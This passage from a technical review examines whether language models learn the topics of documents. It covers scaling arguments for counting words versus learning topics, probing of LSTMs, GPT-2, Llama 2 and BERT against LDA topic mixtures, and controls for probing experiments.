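This threshold doesn't depend on the number of topics. Learning the topics takes on the order of KV/T documents, so counting comes first only if K is well above V/(2G). The table applies these formulas to three of the paper's settings and to a corpus the size of Zhang and colleagues' synthetic one, with G calculated from the paper's exact expression.

| V | T | K | G (nats) | Documents needed for counting | Documents for one token per topic parameter | V/(2G) |
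|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 128 | 512 | 0.23 | 17 | 128 | 70 |
| 64 | 128 | 32 | 0.18 | 91 | 16 | 180 |
| 64 | 128 | 8,192 | 0.18 | 91 | 4,096 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 0.018 | 278,000 | 50 | 28,000 |

With 512 or 8,192 topics, a network should count words before it learns the topics. With 32 topics and 64 words, it should learn the topics without a counting phase. Another reason to expect this when the number of topics, K, is smaller than the number of words, V, is that predictions that average K topics can vary in only K − 1 directions, whereas counting requires V − 1.

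The threshold for counting has weaker support than the scale for topics because it assumes a learner that fits the linear map directly. Cagnetta and Christensen don't prove that a transformer behaves like such a learner.

### Small transformers follow both scales

Their experiments used transformers with one layer, one attention head and no information about word positions. For each combination of V, K, T and N, they tuned the network's width, the learning rate, the batch size and the length of training, then averaged four runs with different topics. The results therefore show what a well-trained network can extract from a corpus rather than what a typical training run achieves.

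They rescaled the loss so that 1 meant uniform guessing and 0 meant the topic-storing optimum. The loss curves for twelve combinations of V and K were spread out when plotted against the number of documents, but fell onto a single curve when plotted against tokens per parameter. That curve approached 0 at the predicted rate. The result was the same for documents of 128, 256 and 512 words. The agreement is impressive because the theory has no constants to adjust.

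They also tested the networks on documents from topics that had not appeared in training. With 512 topics and 32 words, the losses on familiar and new topics at first fell together towards the counting level, as expected if the network applies one rule to every document. With more data, the loss on familiar topics kept falling while the loss on new ones rose. Across vocabulary sizes and numbers of topics, this rise came when NT was close to KV. The initial fall on new topics depended on V and G but not on K, as the counting argument predicts.

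The rise is useful evidence because it can be measured from the network's predictions, without a probe. With 32 topics and 64 words, the trained network did worse than uniform guessing on new topics. A network that stores topics can do this badly because it treats every document as if it came from one of the topics it knows. A network that only counts words would have done as well on new topics as on familiar ones.

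The transformers also needed less data than spectral methods would as the number of topics grew. A spectral method starts from a table of how often each pair of words occurs in the same document. If K is no larger than V, the table has one large eigenvalue of about 1/V, which reflects overall word frequencies, and K − 1 small ones of about 1/(KV), which reflect differences between topics. Estimating the table from N independent pairs adds noise of about 1.5/√(NV), so the small eigenvalues exceed the noise only when N is at least on the order of K²V.

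Doubling the number of topics therefore quadruples the data that the spectral method needs but only doubles what the transformers need. Only these growth rates can be compared, because one calculation counts word pairs and the other counts all the tokens in whole documents. The difference in growth suggests that the transformers learn from more than pairwise co-occurrence. A learner that can identify a document's topic can use all of that document's words to improve its estimate of the topic, which a table of pairs doesn't allow.

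### Does counting always give way to topics?

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a growing corpus will always end the counting phase unless something limits the network's size or training. Earlier studies of in-context learning, a network's ability to adapt to a task from examples in its input, disagree about this.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on a fixed set of linear regression problems. Each problem had a hidden vector of eight numbers, analogous to a topic. With up to about 64 problems, the network behaved as if it were choosing among stored solutions and did badly on new problems. Beyond a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 problems, more training data moved the network towards ridge regression, a general method that also works on new problems, even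 though storing the problems would have given a lower training loss.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) dispute that result in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained transformers on regression and on draws from a fixed set of urns. The draws are generated in the same way as Cagnetta and Christensen's documents, with urns in place of topics. They describe the network's output as a weighted average of a storing predictor and a general one. The weight depends on how much storing lowers the loss and how much complexity it adds, with three constants fitted to the networks' predictions. In their regression experiments, networks past the threshold kept moving towards the storing predictor, and faster than they moved towards the general one. With a constant learning rate, this movement levelled off before the networks had fully switched.

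In Wurgaft and colleagues' work, the number of training steps before the switch grows faster than linearly with the number of urns, whereas in Cagnetta and Christensen's theory, the number of documents needed grows only linearly. The two results are compatible because training can take longer to find the topics than the information in the data would require.

Network size may explain much of the disagreement. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. They found evidence that, above a certain number of chains, the general rule persists indefinitely because the network can't reliably store and retrieve any of them. Cagnetta and Christensen avoided such a limit by using wider networks for larger K. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from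 memorization to generalization* (2024) also reports that either a network's capacity or its rate of learning can set the threshold, depending on the architecture.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes a theory in which the general rule is approximately a simplified version of the storing solution. In this theory, a network reaches the simplified version on the way to the full one, rather than switching between separate strategies. If that holds for topic models, a network in the counting phase has already begun a crude form of topic inference.

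A network may also learn the topics and count words at the same time. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) found that small transformers represent familiar tasks as weighted averages of learned vectors, and adapt to new tasks in a nearly separate set of directions. A probe trained only on documents from familiar topics could therefore miss the counting entirely. For networks that store the topics, *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai) used linear regression to recover the belief-state geometry of a mixture of sources from a transformer.

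### Five topics and a million tokens

If each document in Zhang and colleagues' synthetic corpus had used only one topic, the corpus's million tokens would have provided 200 tokens per topic parameter. Not knowing the topics exactly would then add about 0.0025 nats per word to the loss, so a well-trained network should learn them. Counting would need 28 times as many documents as the corpus contained.

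The figure for counting is for topics drawn with η = 1. With a smaller η, words repeat more often within a document, so counting becomes worthwhile sooner. But G can't exceed log V, or 6.9 nats, so counting would still need at least 720 documents, whereas 50 documents are enough for one token per topic parameter. With five topics, therefore, counting can't come first at any η.

By analogy, the theory supports the view that Zhang and colleagues' transformer learned the topics. It doesn't explain BERT-tiny's poor results at higher α, because all the corpora were the same size.

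### Mixed-topic documents

The analogy is better founded for the topics β than for each document's mixture θ. The information argument requires independent documents, a fixed number of parameters, and enough words per document to identify the topics, but it does not require one topic per document. LDA's documents are independent once β and α are fixed, and the likelihood averages over their mixtures, so for known α there are still K(V − 1) free parameters. The formula for the extra loss therefore still holds for large N, though it may take more documents to become accurate because a word in a mixed document gives less information about any one topic.

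Statistical error bounds for topic models depend on the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Bing, Bunea and Wegkamp (2018), in *A fast algorithm with minimax optimal guarantees for topic models*, studied mixed-topic documents in which every topic has an anchor word. They measured a topic's error as the sum of the absolute errors in its word probabilities. If most words are not anchors, no method can guarantee an error for the worst-estimated topic below a constant times √(KV/(NT)). At 200 tokens per parameter, the square root is 0.07. *Likelihood estimation of sparse topic distributions in topic models* (2021) describes conditions under which an existing estimator achieves the best possible rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. These results describe the accuracy that the data allow, but they don't establish whether a transformer reaches it.

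When a document has one topic, the probability of every wrong topic shrinks exponentially as the document gets longer. But for mixed documents, *Assigning Topics to Documents by Successive Projections* (2021) proves that the error in the estimated topic proportions θ shrinks only as 1/√T, which is 0.1 for a 100-word document, however many other documents are available. A larger training corpus would therefore have helped the transformer learn the topics, but it couldn't have made the estimated mixture of a 100-word document much more accurate.

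### What the scale suggests about natural text

WikiText-103 contains just over 100 million tokens. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 100 tokens per parameter with 20 topics, 20 with 100 topics, and one with 2,000 topics. Pretrained language models read far more text than this, so the amount of data shouldn't prevent them from learning topics as broad as those in a typical LDA fit.

The calculation doesn't show that they learn those particular topics. In the theory the number of topics, K, is fixed, while in real text the number of subjects depends on how finely you divide them, and new documents keep adding more. Raventós and colleagues raise the same difficulty about their own results, since it isn't clear how to sort a language corpus into tasks or measure how diverse those tasks are. A language model could store common subjects and, for rare ones, rely on words repeating within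 the document. For example, an article about a small town keeps using the town's name, which no broad topic would predict.

Word frequencies are also very uneven in real text, whereas in the theory all words are equally common on average. A corpus may contain plenty of evidence about which topics use "storm" and almost none about a technical term that occurs five times. A model could therefore learn a topic's common words long before its rare ones, and the average number of tokens per parameter does not reflect this difference.

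Finally, the networks in Cagnetta and Christensen's experiments had hidden states at least as wide as their vocabularies, whereas those in GPT-2 and in Zhang and colleagues' synthetic transformer are much narrower. A final hidden state that narrow can't produce the exact add-one prediction for every context, because that requires raising each word's probability separately. A mixture of a few topics needs far fewer dimensions. Narrow hidden states may therefore favour topics over full counting in language models, but Cagnetta and Christensen's experiments didn't test such networks.

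## Probing pretrained models on newsgroup posts and Wikipedia against a fitted LDA

The true topic mixtures of real documents are unknown, so researchers probe networks for the mixtures from a fitted topic model instead. Zheng and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on each collection of documents and probed those. Zhang and colleagues probed GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT, which were pretrained on large general collections. In both studies, trained networks did much better than untrained ones. The pretrained models differed far less from one another, in some cases by a single document.

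### Language models with an added topic component

Between 2017 and 2020, several groups built topic-guided language models, which combine a recurrent network with a topic model. The network was supposed to handle grammar and local phrasing while the topic model tracked the subject. In most published results, the hybrids predicted text better than plain networks. If a plain network already infers the topic, though, the added topic model should be redundant.

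Zheng and colleagues tested four of these hybrids. Two of them, TopicRNN and VRTM, add a topic term to the score that an LSTM gives each word. If s(w) is the LSTM's score for word w and bₖ(w) is topic k's score for it, TopicRNN predicts

p(w) ∝ exp(s(w) + Σₖ θₖ bₖ(w))

VRTM makes a separate prediction for each topic and averages the K predictions according to θ, much as LDA averages its topic-word distributions. Both models are designed to apply the topic term only to content words, because topic models handle words such as "the" badly. The other two hybrids, TDLM and rGBN-RNN, train a topic model on the document's word counts alongside the LSTM and feed the topic vector into the LSTM's hidden state.

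The test collections were Associated Press articles, film reviews, written texts from the British National Corpus, and WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles. The table gives perplexity on held-out documents. A perplexity of 56.5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 56.5 equally likely words. Each hybrid appears below the plain LSTM that matches it most closely.

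| Model | Associated Press | Film reviews | British National Corpus | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, current sentence only | 65.0 | 76.8 | 112.9 | 115.3 |
| LSTM, all earlier words | 56.5 | 73.1 | 96.4 | 90.7 |
| TopicRNN | 56.6 | 73.0 | 96.8 | 93.2 |
| VRTM | 56.8 | 73.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| LSTM with an extra gating layer | 53.5 | 68.8 | 91.2 | 89.9 |
| TDLM | 53.7 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
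| Three-layer LSTM | 51.9 | 66.6 | 88.8 | 89.5 |
| rGBN-RNN | 52.6 | 64.8 | 97.7 | failed to train |

rGBN-RNN is the only hybrid that clearly beats a plain network, and it does so only on film reviews. It has about 1.5 times as many weights as its comparison LSTM, not counting word embeddings, and it does much worse on the British National Corpus. In the other comparisons, the hybrids match the plain networks or do worse.

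The earlier papers had found an advantage mainly because they used weaker baselines. Most compared their hybrid with an LSTM that saw only the current sentence, so only the hybrid had information about the rest of the document, through its topic vector. On Associated Press articles, TDLM has a perplexity of 53.7, compared with 65.0 for such an LSTM. Letting the LSTM carry its hidden state from one sentence to the next lowers its perplexity to 56.5 without extra computation, and adding the gating layer that TDLM also has lowers it to 53.5. Worse, some earlier evaluations calculated the topic vector from the whole document, including words that the model had yet to predict.

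The sentence-only LSTM still shows how much all the earlier sentences together improve prediction. Converted from perplexity to loss, the gain is 0.14 nats per word on the Associated Press articles, out of a total loss of about 4.2. It ranges from 0.05 nats on film reviews to 0.24 on WikiText-2. The topic accounts for only part of this gain, since earlier sentences also supply names, style and the storyline. Most of what an LSTM has to learn about text therefore has little to do with tracking the topic across a document, although the current sentence also gives some evidence of the topic.

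### What the plain LSTM's hidden states contain

To find out why the added topics didn't help, Zheng and colleagues probed the plain LSTM. They divided each document into 30-word chunks and took the network's hidden state at the start of each chunk, when it had read only the preceding text. They then trained a linear model on these hidden states to predict the proportions of 100 topics that TDLM had estimated from the same text. The untrained baseline was an LSTM with random weights.

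| Collection | Variance explained, trained | Variance explained, untrained | Largest topic correct, trained | Largest topic correct, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | 62% | 13% | 34% | 4% |
| Film reviews | 40% | 2% | 18% | 3% |
| British National Corpus | 38% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| WikiText-2 | 35% | 2% | 51% | 13% |

Training made a large difference on all four collections. The two measures rank the collections differently. WikiText-2 has the lowest explained variance but the highest accuracy on a document's largest topic, which was among the probe's top five predictions 86% of the time. The rankings differ partly because the researchers took logarithms of the proportions before fitting the probe, so the difference between 0.01% and 0.1% counts as much as one between 5% and 50%. Explained variance therefore depends heavily on topics that make up very little of a document.

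When the target was TopicRNN's topic vector, the same LSTM scored much lower. The probe explained 7% to 23% of the variance, and on WikiText-2 it identified the largest topic in 20.8% of cases, hardly more than the 19.7% with random weights. TopicRNN's topics are also much worse. One of its topics from the Associated Press articles begins "arriving, unsuccessful, wash., fail, audio", while one of TDLM's begins "stolen, robber, robbed, store, robbery".

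Zheng and colleagues measured this difference with a coherence score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when a topic's top words tend to occur near each other. On the Associated Press articles, TDLM scored 0.18, LDA 0.13 and TopicRNN −0.33. So the LSTM's hidden states predict topics that look like subjects much better than topics that look like arbitrary groups of words. We would expect this if the network encodes subject matter, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two hybrids. TopicRNN's vectors may also be harder to predict for other reasons, such as its use of a Gaussian rather than a Dirichlet distribution for θ.

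Even with TDLM as the target, the probe leaves between 38% and 65% of the variance unexplained. If the unexplained part were useful for prediction, TDLM should have had an advantage, since it receives the whole vector. It had none, which fits the view of Zheng and colleagues that predicting words doesn't require the exact vector. But the LSTM could also hold the rest in a form that a linear probe can't read, and some of the variance may reflect peculiarities of the network that TDLM uses to turn word counts into proportions.

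The study covers small networks, with 2 to 8 million weights excluding word embeddings, each trained on at most 20 million tokens. The researchers expected transformers to be even better at capturing topics without an explicit topic component.

### Probing GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT for LDA's topics

Zhang and colleagues tested transformers against LDA on two collections of text. The first, 20 Newsgroups, consists of nearly 20,000 posts to 20 online discussion groups from the 1990s, on subjects such as hockey, cryptography and religion. The second, WikiText-103, is a larger collection of Wikipedia articles.

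They trained their linear softmax probes to predict the mixtures from LDA fits with 20 and 100 topics, and repeated the fits with three random seeds so that the results wouldn't depend on one way of dividing a collection into topics. The untrained baseline was GPT-2 with random weights.

The table shows how often the probe identified the largest of 20 topics in documents held out from the probe's training. The "errors removed" columns, calculated from the accuracies, give the share of the untrained network's errors that a trained network avoids.

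| Network | 20 Newsgroups | Errors removed | WikiText-103 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61.4% | 47% | 86.7% | 68% |
| Llama 2 | 62.6% | 49% | 87.3% | 70% |
| BERT | 56.3% | 40% | 84.9% | 64% |
| GPT-2, random weights | 27.3% | – | 58.1% | – |

Pretraining more than doubles accuracy on the newsgroup posts and raises it by 27 to 29 points on Wikipedia. None of the three models was trained to predict LDA's topics, so the gains support the claim that learning to predict text makes topic information easier to read from the hidden states.

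The untrained network's 58.1% on Wikipedia shows that part of the task is easy. A long article contains so many topical words that a probe can often identify the main subject even from a random network's scrambled representation of them. WikiText-103 articles average about 3,600 tokens, while most newsgroup posts are far shorter. Neither this study nor that of Zheng and colleagues compared its probe with one trained directly on word counts, so it is unclear how much a network adds to those counts.

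Length also affects how precisely LDA estimates the target. By the 1/√T rule for mixed documents, the estimated proportions for a post of 200 words are about four times as uncertain as those for an article of 3,600 words. In a short post on two subjects, LDA may rank one topic first only by chance. Even a network that represented the post's topics perfectly would often fail to match that ranking, so part of the gap between 61% and 87% probably comes from LDA's uncertainty rather than from a shortcoming of the networks. One could roughly estimate the highest score to expect by splitting each post's words randomly in half, fitting LDA to each half with the topics held fixed, and checking how often the two fits agree on the largest topic.

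### Sixty Wikipedia articles

The WikiText-103 results come from only 60 test articles, so an accuracy of 86.7% has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points from the choice of articles. Averaging over three LDA seeds reduces the error from LDA but not this sampling error, because every seed uses the same 60 articles.

Each article counts for 1.7 points, so GPT-2's lead of 1.8 points over BERT is about one article. Llama 2's lead over GPT-2 is a third of that. Because all the networks were tested on the same articles, the error in the difference between two of them is smaller than one would expect from the figure of 4.4 points, but no test on 60 articles could rank networks this close together. Chance is very unlikely to explain the advantage of pretraining, however, since GPT-2 identified the main topic in about 17 more articles than its untrained version did.

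The newsgroup results are a better basis for comparing networks. The collection's standard test portion has about 7,500 posts, which would give a standard error of about 0.6 points. BERT scored 5.1 points below GPT-2, a difference much larger than that error.

### Model size, layers and training objective

Llama 2 scores only slightly higher than GPT-2 at recovering 20 broad topics, although it predicts text far better. Its smallest version has 7 billion weights, while the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. Its hidden states are also longer, which gives a linear probe more numbers to work with.

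A likely explanation is that broad topics are among the easier things to learn from text. Based on the information argument in the previous section, learning 20 topics probably takes little data by the standards of pretraining, so GPT-2 may already have learned most of what LDA can measure. Noise in the LDA estimates would have the same effect, because it would cap every network's score. Either way, larger models may still represent subjects better than small ones, because this test can't detect finer distinctions within one of the 20 topics, such as that between two kinds of heart surgery.

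With 100 topics on WikiText-103, Llama 2 reached 70.4% and BERT 72.4%, reversing their order. The difference is again about one article. Probe size may also contribute, since a larger probe can more easily fit accidental patterns in its training documents. Reading 100 topics from Llama 2's hidden states, which have at least 4,096 numbers each, takes more than 400,000 weights, compared with about 77,000 for the standard version of BERT.

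Zhang and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that the choice of layer made little difference. This is somewhat surprising if we expect the network to infer the topic gradually as it processes the text. If early layers do nearly as well as late ones, much of the information the probe uses may come from the vectors for individual words, since training has already placed related words close together. Later layers would then mostly pass this information along. This explanation resembles the word-embedding solution that Li and colleagues analysed in a one-layer transformer, and it would be enough to produce good probe scores without any explicit inference about θ.

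Next-token prediction has a modest advantage over masked prediction. BERT achieves 85% of GPT-2's improvement over random weights on newsgroup posts and 94% on Wikipedia. In the synthetic experiment, BERT-tiny fell far behind the next-word model at α = 0.8 and α = 1. The full BERT's much better result is consistent with the suspicion that BERT-tiny had not trained properly. The comparison isn't decisive, because LDA fits to real text usually have mixtures dominated by a few topics, and BERT-tiny did well in the synthetic setting closest to this.

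We also can't attribute the remaining gap to the training objective alone. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, while GPT-2 was trained on web pages, with Wikipedia removed. Informal newsgroup posts may be more like GPT-2's training text. BERT's deficit is smaller on Wikipedia, as this would predict, but with 60 articles that could be chance. The models also have different context limits: 512 tokens for BERT, 1,024 for GPT-2 and 4,096 for Llama 2. Isolating the effect of the objective would require training the same architecture on the same text with each objective.

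### Topic recovery and word prediction

A network that relies on θ to predict words should predict them worse in documents where it represents θ poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a mixed-effects model, a form of regression that allows for differences between groups of observations. Across 701,243 tokens, better topic recovery went with better word prediction. The coefficient was −0.15, and the residual spread, the variation between tokens that the regression left unexplained, was 3.22.

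The effect is therefore about a twentieth of the residual spread. If topic accuracy runs from 0 to 1, it can account for at most about 0.05% of the variation between tokens. Most of that variation has nothing to do with an article's subject. For example, "of" is easy to predict after "because" in any article, and a surname is hard to predict the first time it appears. A very small effect is therefore not evidence against the use claim.

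The large number of tokens also makes the result look more certain than it is. The probe makes one prediction per document, so all the tokens in a document share the same topic score, and the number of independent observations is closer to the number of documents than the number of tokens. How far the regression corrects for this depends on whether it groups tokens by document.

A more basic problem is that the researchers observed this correlation without changing anything in the network. It would appear even if the network never used its topic information, because some documents are easier than others. A conventional article about a hurricane uses the typical vocabulary of its topic throughout, so its topic mixture is easy for LDA to estimate and for the probe to recover, and its wording is easy to predict. A rambling post with unusual spelling is difficult in all these respects.

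Comparing different kinds of words within the same document would be more informative, because differences in the general difficulty of documents would partly cancel out. If the network uses θ, a poor representation of θ should hurt its predictions of words such as "hurricane" and "winds" much more than its predictions of "the" and "of".

### The published version and newer models

The 2025 journal version of *What Should Embeddings Embed?* incorporates the topic experiments, and its abstract reports that large language models encode "topic mixtures inferred by latent Dirichlet allocation". This wording makes clear that the mixtures come from LDA, so it is more careful than the title of the 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which refers to recovering topic distributions from language models. The abstract names no models and doesn't mention repeating the experiments on newer ones.

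No one appears to have published a repeat of the LDA probe on models from 2025 or 2026. The existing evidence comes from models released between 2018 and 2023, which are far weaker than current ones. Results for GPT-2 and Llama 2 differed only slightly, so a newer model would probably also encode broad topics. But after current models learn to predict text, developers train them extensively to follow instructions and solve problems. That training might change how a model represents a document's subject, or how easily a linear probe can read it.

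Recent work has begun using language models to build better topic models. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) gives a language model a document together with a prompt and takes the last hidden state of the final layer. A topic model takes this vector as input and learns to reproduce a target derived from the language model's next-token probabilities. In one type of topic model the paper considers, all information must pass through a short list of topic proportions, so training produces a topic mixture for each document and a word distribution for each topic.

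In the paper's interpretation, which is close to the argument from exchangeability, the language model makes an implicit Bayesian prediction over hidden concepts, and the topic model turns it into explicit topics. The method finds the topics that best reproduce the language model's own predictions, instead of fixing them in advance as a probe for LDA's mixtures does. The network therefore doesn't have to match LDA, but the topic model would compress the predictions into K proportions even if the language model had no such topics inside it.

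## What a successful probe leaves open, and the controls that narrow it

A linear probe can predict LDA's topic mixtures much better from GPT-2's hidden states than from those of an untrained network. The score alone doesn't show how much of the topic inference the probe did, or how high a score was possible with this target. Most of the controls for these problems come from research on grammar and can be adapted to topics.

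### Word counts may be enough

LDA's posterior on θ depends only on a document's word counts, so a hidden state that preserved those counts would contain all the information a probe needs to predict the posterior.

Averaging hidden states over a document makes this a serious possibility. Suppose the hidden state at each position were just an arbitrary vector e(v) for the word v at that position. If v occurs C(v) times among T words, the average is

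Σᵥ (C(v) / T) e(v)

A linear probe on this average adds up a score for each word, as the word embedder did when it beat the transformer in the synthetic experiment. Zhang and colleagues used averages for every pretrained model they probed because averages recovered topics best. The objection therefore applies to all their main results on natural text.

The obvious control is to train the same kind of probe on word counts. LDA computed its topic mixtures from those counts, so a count probe with enough training documents should predict them very well, and a lower score for a probe on hidden states doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to encode topics. For 10,000 words and 20 topics, the count probe also has 200,000 weights, compared with about 15,000 for a probe on GPT-2.

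Two smaller baselines are more informative. One multiplies the counts by a fixed random matrix to get 768 numbers, which is equivalent to giving each word an arbitrary vector. The other averages the network's input embeddings, the word vectors it looks up before any attention. If the random vectors do as well as the final layer, the score isn't evidence that the network learned anything about topics. If the input embeddings do as well as the final layer but the random vectors don't, the network has learned which words belong together, but the score doesn't show that it infers a topic from context.

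Probing only the last token's hidden state also limits the problem, because information about earlier words can reach that state only through attention. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on single tokens at 100 points through each newsgroup post, and these were more accurate where GPT-2 predicted words better. Single-token probes still need an untrained network as a baseline, because its nearly uniform attention also produces a rough average of the words. The last token of an article is often a full stop, where the topic may be of little use for predicting what comes next, so a position just before a noun would be a fairer test.

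### Withholding words from the probe

A sharper test is to train the probe on documents with some words removed, then test it on documents whose only topical words are the removed ones. Suppose the removed words are "hurricane" and "cyclone". The probe should still identify the weather topic if the network has learned that these words resemble "storm", but if the network gives words arbitrary vectors, the probe will have no useful scores for these two and will do no better than chance.

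For synthetic documents, the experimenter can split the vocabulary in two, train the probe on one half and test it on the other. Each topic should divide its probability about equally between the halves, because otherwise the split itself would make some topics look more likely.

Removing words from natural text is harder. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) faces a similar problem in studying how a property of a text, such as positive wording in a review, affects readers. A representation learned from the full text encodes the property through the words that define it, such as "loved" and "hated", so the paper removes those words first. Deletion leaves no trace in a bag of words, but it damages the sentences that a language model reads, so for language models the paper replaces the words with a mask symbol. It shows that the pattern of masks can itself reveal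 the property. An article with 40 masked weather words would be easy to recognise by its masks alone, so a topic experiment should mask the same share of words in every document.

This test, like the crossed control in the synthetic experiment, can rule out arbitrary word vectors, but it doesn't show that the network computes a posterior over θ.

### What the hidden state adds to the counts

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose a way to measure what a hidden state h adds to a baseline B. They train one probe on B and h together and another on B with zeros in place of h, then subtract:

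gain = performance(B, h) − performance(B, 0)

The more common method subtracts the score for B alone from the score for h alone. This can be misleading when h and B contain different information. A hidden state that contained only information missing from the counts would score lower than the counts, even though it adds information to them.

The gain depends on both how much information there is and how easily the probe can use it. Hewitt and colleagues point out that an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version but is far less useful. Since the counts already determine LDA's posterior on θ, a positive gain over them has two likely explanations. Either the network has done part of the inference and stored the result in a form that a linear probe can use, or the probe on the counts had too few training documents to learn a score for every word.

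To test whether the hidden state contains information about topics that the word counts don't, an experimenter needs a target from text the network hasn't processed. One could fit θ to the second half of each article, then probe the hidden state at the end of the first half, with the first half's counts as the baseline. In LDA documents with known topics, no predictor can beat the posterior mean calculated from the counts. In real articles, word order can help. For example, the first half of an article about a politician may cover her early career as a swimmer and be full of sports words, but a reader of its first sentence knows that politics will follow.

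Conditional probing also helps compare layers. Hewitt and colleagues applied it to ELMo, a recurrent language model, with the input layer as the baseline. In the usual comparison, the first layer above the input improved a probe for parts of speech by 0.20 bits and the second by 0.16. In the conditional comparison, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the difference between the layers came from information already in the input layer. Zhang and colleagues found similar topic scores across layers, but those scores could likewise reflect individual words in the early layers and an inferred subject in the later ones.

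### How much the probe can learn by itself

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much the probe itself contributes by training it on a meaningless task. The paper assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. The table shows results for ELMo's first layer.

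| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have memorised most of them. The linear probe also memorised a lot, so the linear probes in topic research need this control too.

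A nonlinear probe can also calculate quantities that the network didn't. In the Gaussian experiments of *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, adding a hidden layer to the probe improved its recovery of the posterior's higher moments. Those moments are functions of the mean and variance of the numbers seen so far, so the probe may have calculated them itself.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. For topics, these labels have to be learnable from the words. If each document received a random topic mixture, no probe could predict the mixtures of new documents, and the control would be uninformative. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) gives each word a random vector of grammatical features, drawn to match how common each feature is in the real data. For topics,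 one could take LDA's topic-word distributions, randomly swap words of similar frequency, and infer each document's mixture from the scrambled topics. An article's weather words would then be scattered across many topics, so the mixtures would be more even than the real ones. The experimenter should therefore compare each score with the chance level for its own task.

Random-label accuracy depends on both the probe and how easily the hidden states reveal which word is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy drops substantially when the probe reads a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the control task for every word that appeared in training. Low selectivity may therefore mean only that a network preserves word identity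 well. For topics, selectivity is best read as a measure of how much easier real topics are to decode than arbitrary groupings of the same words.

### Measuring how quickly the probe learns

Accuracy also ignores how much training the probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace it with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. One version, the online code, works as follows:

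1. Send the first 0.1% of the labels with a code that treats all labels as equally likely.
2. Train a probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block.
3. Repeat with larger and larger blocks until all the labels have been sent.

The total code length is short if the probe predicts well after training on only a few examples. The table shows their results for a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

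| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real labels | Code length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer above the input | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |

Probe accuracy on the input layer is higher for random labels than for real ones. Code lengths give the more sensible result that real labels are easier to learn, and the difference is far greater in the layer above. The method needs little change for topic mixtures, since each document's cross-entropy can serve as its code length.

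A simpler alternative is to repeat the probe with fewer training examples. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares trained LSTMs with an untrained one on two grammatical tasks. With all the labelled data, the untrained network scored only 3 and 8 percentage points below the best language model on the two tasks. With 1% of the data, it scored below every trained network and even below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent label. Untrained networks preserved the identity of neighbouring words better than any trained one, which explains how a probe with many examples could do so well on an untrained network.

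Zhang and colleagues trained their newsgroup probes on 11,314 posts and their Wikipedia probes on 28,475 articles. Training the probes on only about 100 documents would show whether the advantage of pretraining grows, as we would expect if pretrained networks had already organised words by subject.

### What counts as chance

Zhang and colleagues give 5% as the accuracy of random guessing among 20 topics. This is correct for a uniform guess, but a probe can do much better without using the document if some topics are more common than others. If one topic is the largest in 24% of documents and each of the other 19 is the largest in 4%, a probe that always predicts the most common topic is right 24% of the time.

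LDA fits to real text often include a broad topic of general words, so some topics are likely to be more common than others. The right baseline for a probe's accuracy at predicting a document's largest topic is therefore the share of test documents whose largest topic is the one that is most often largest in the probe's training data. For measures that compare whole mixtures, the baseline is the error from always predicting the average mixture.

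An untrained network usually gives an even higher baseline. With 100 topics, uniform guessing would score 1%, but Zhang and colleagues' untrained GPT-2 scored 13.8% on newsgroup posts and 32.9% on Wikipedia. They didn't report how common each topic was, so we can't tell how much of those scores came from information in the words and how much from guessing the most common topic. A study should report both baselines and compare its trained networks with the higher one.

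### True mixtures, posterior means and posterior samples

The best score a probe can reach depends on which version of θ it has to predict. Zhang and colleagues used the true mixture for synthetic documents and a random sample from LDA's posterior on θ for natural text. A third option is the posterior mean, which, by the exchangeability argument, a perfect predictor's last hidden state must contain.

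Let m be the posterior mean and g any prediction computed from the document. The average squared error against the true mixture is

E‖g − θ‖² = E‖g − m‖² + E‖θ − m‖²

The first term is the probe's real error, and the second is the posterior variance, which no probe can reduce. The same formula holds when θ is a posterior sample, because a sample varies around m just as the true value does if the model is correct.

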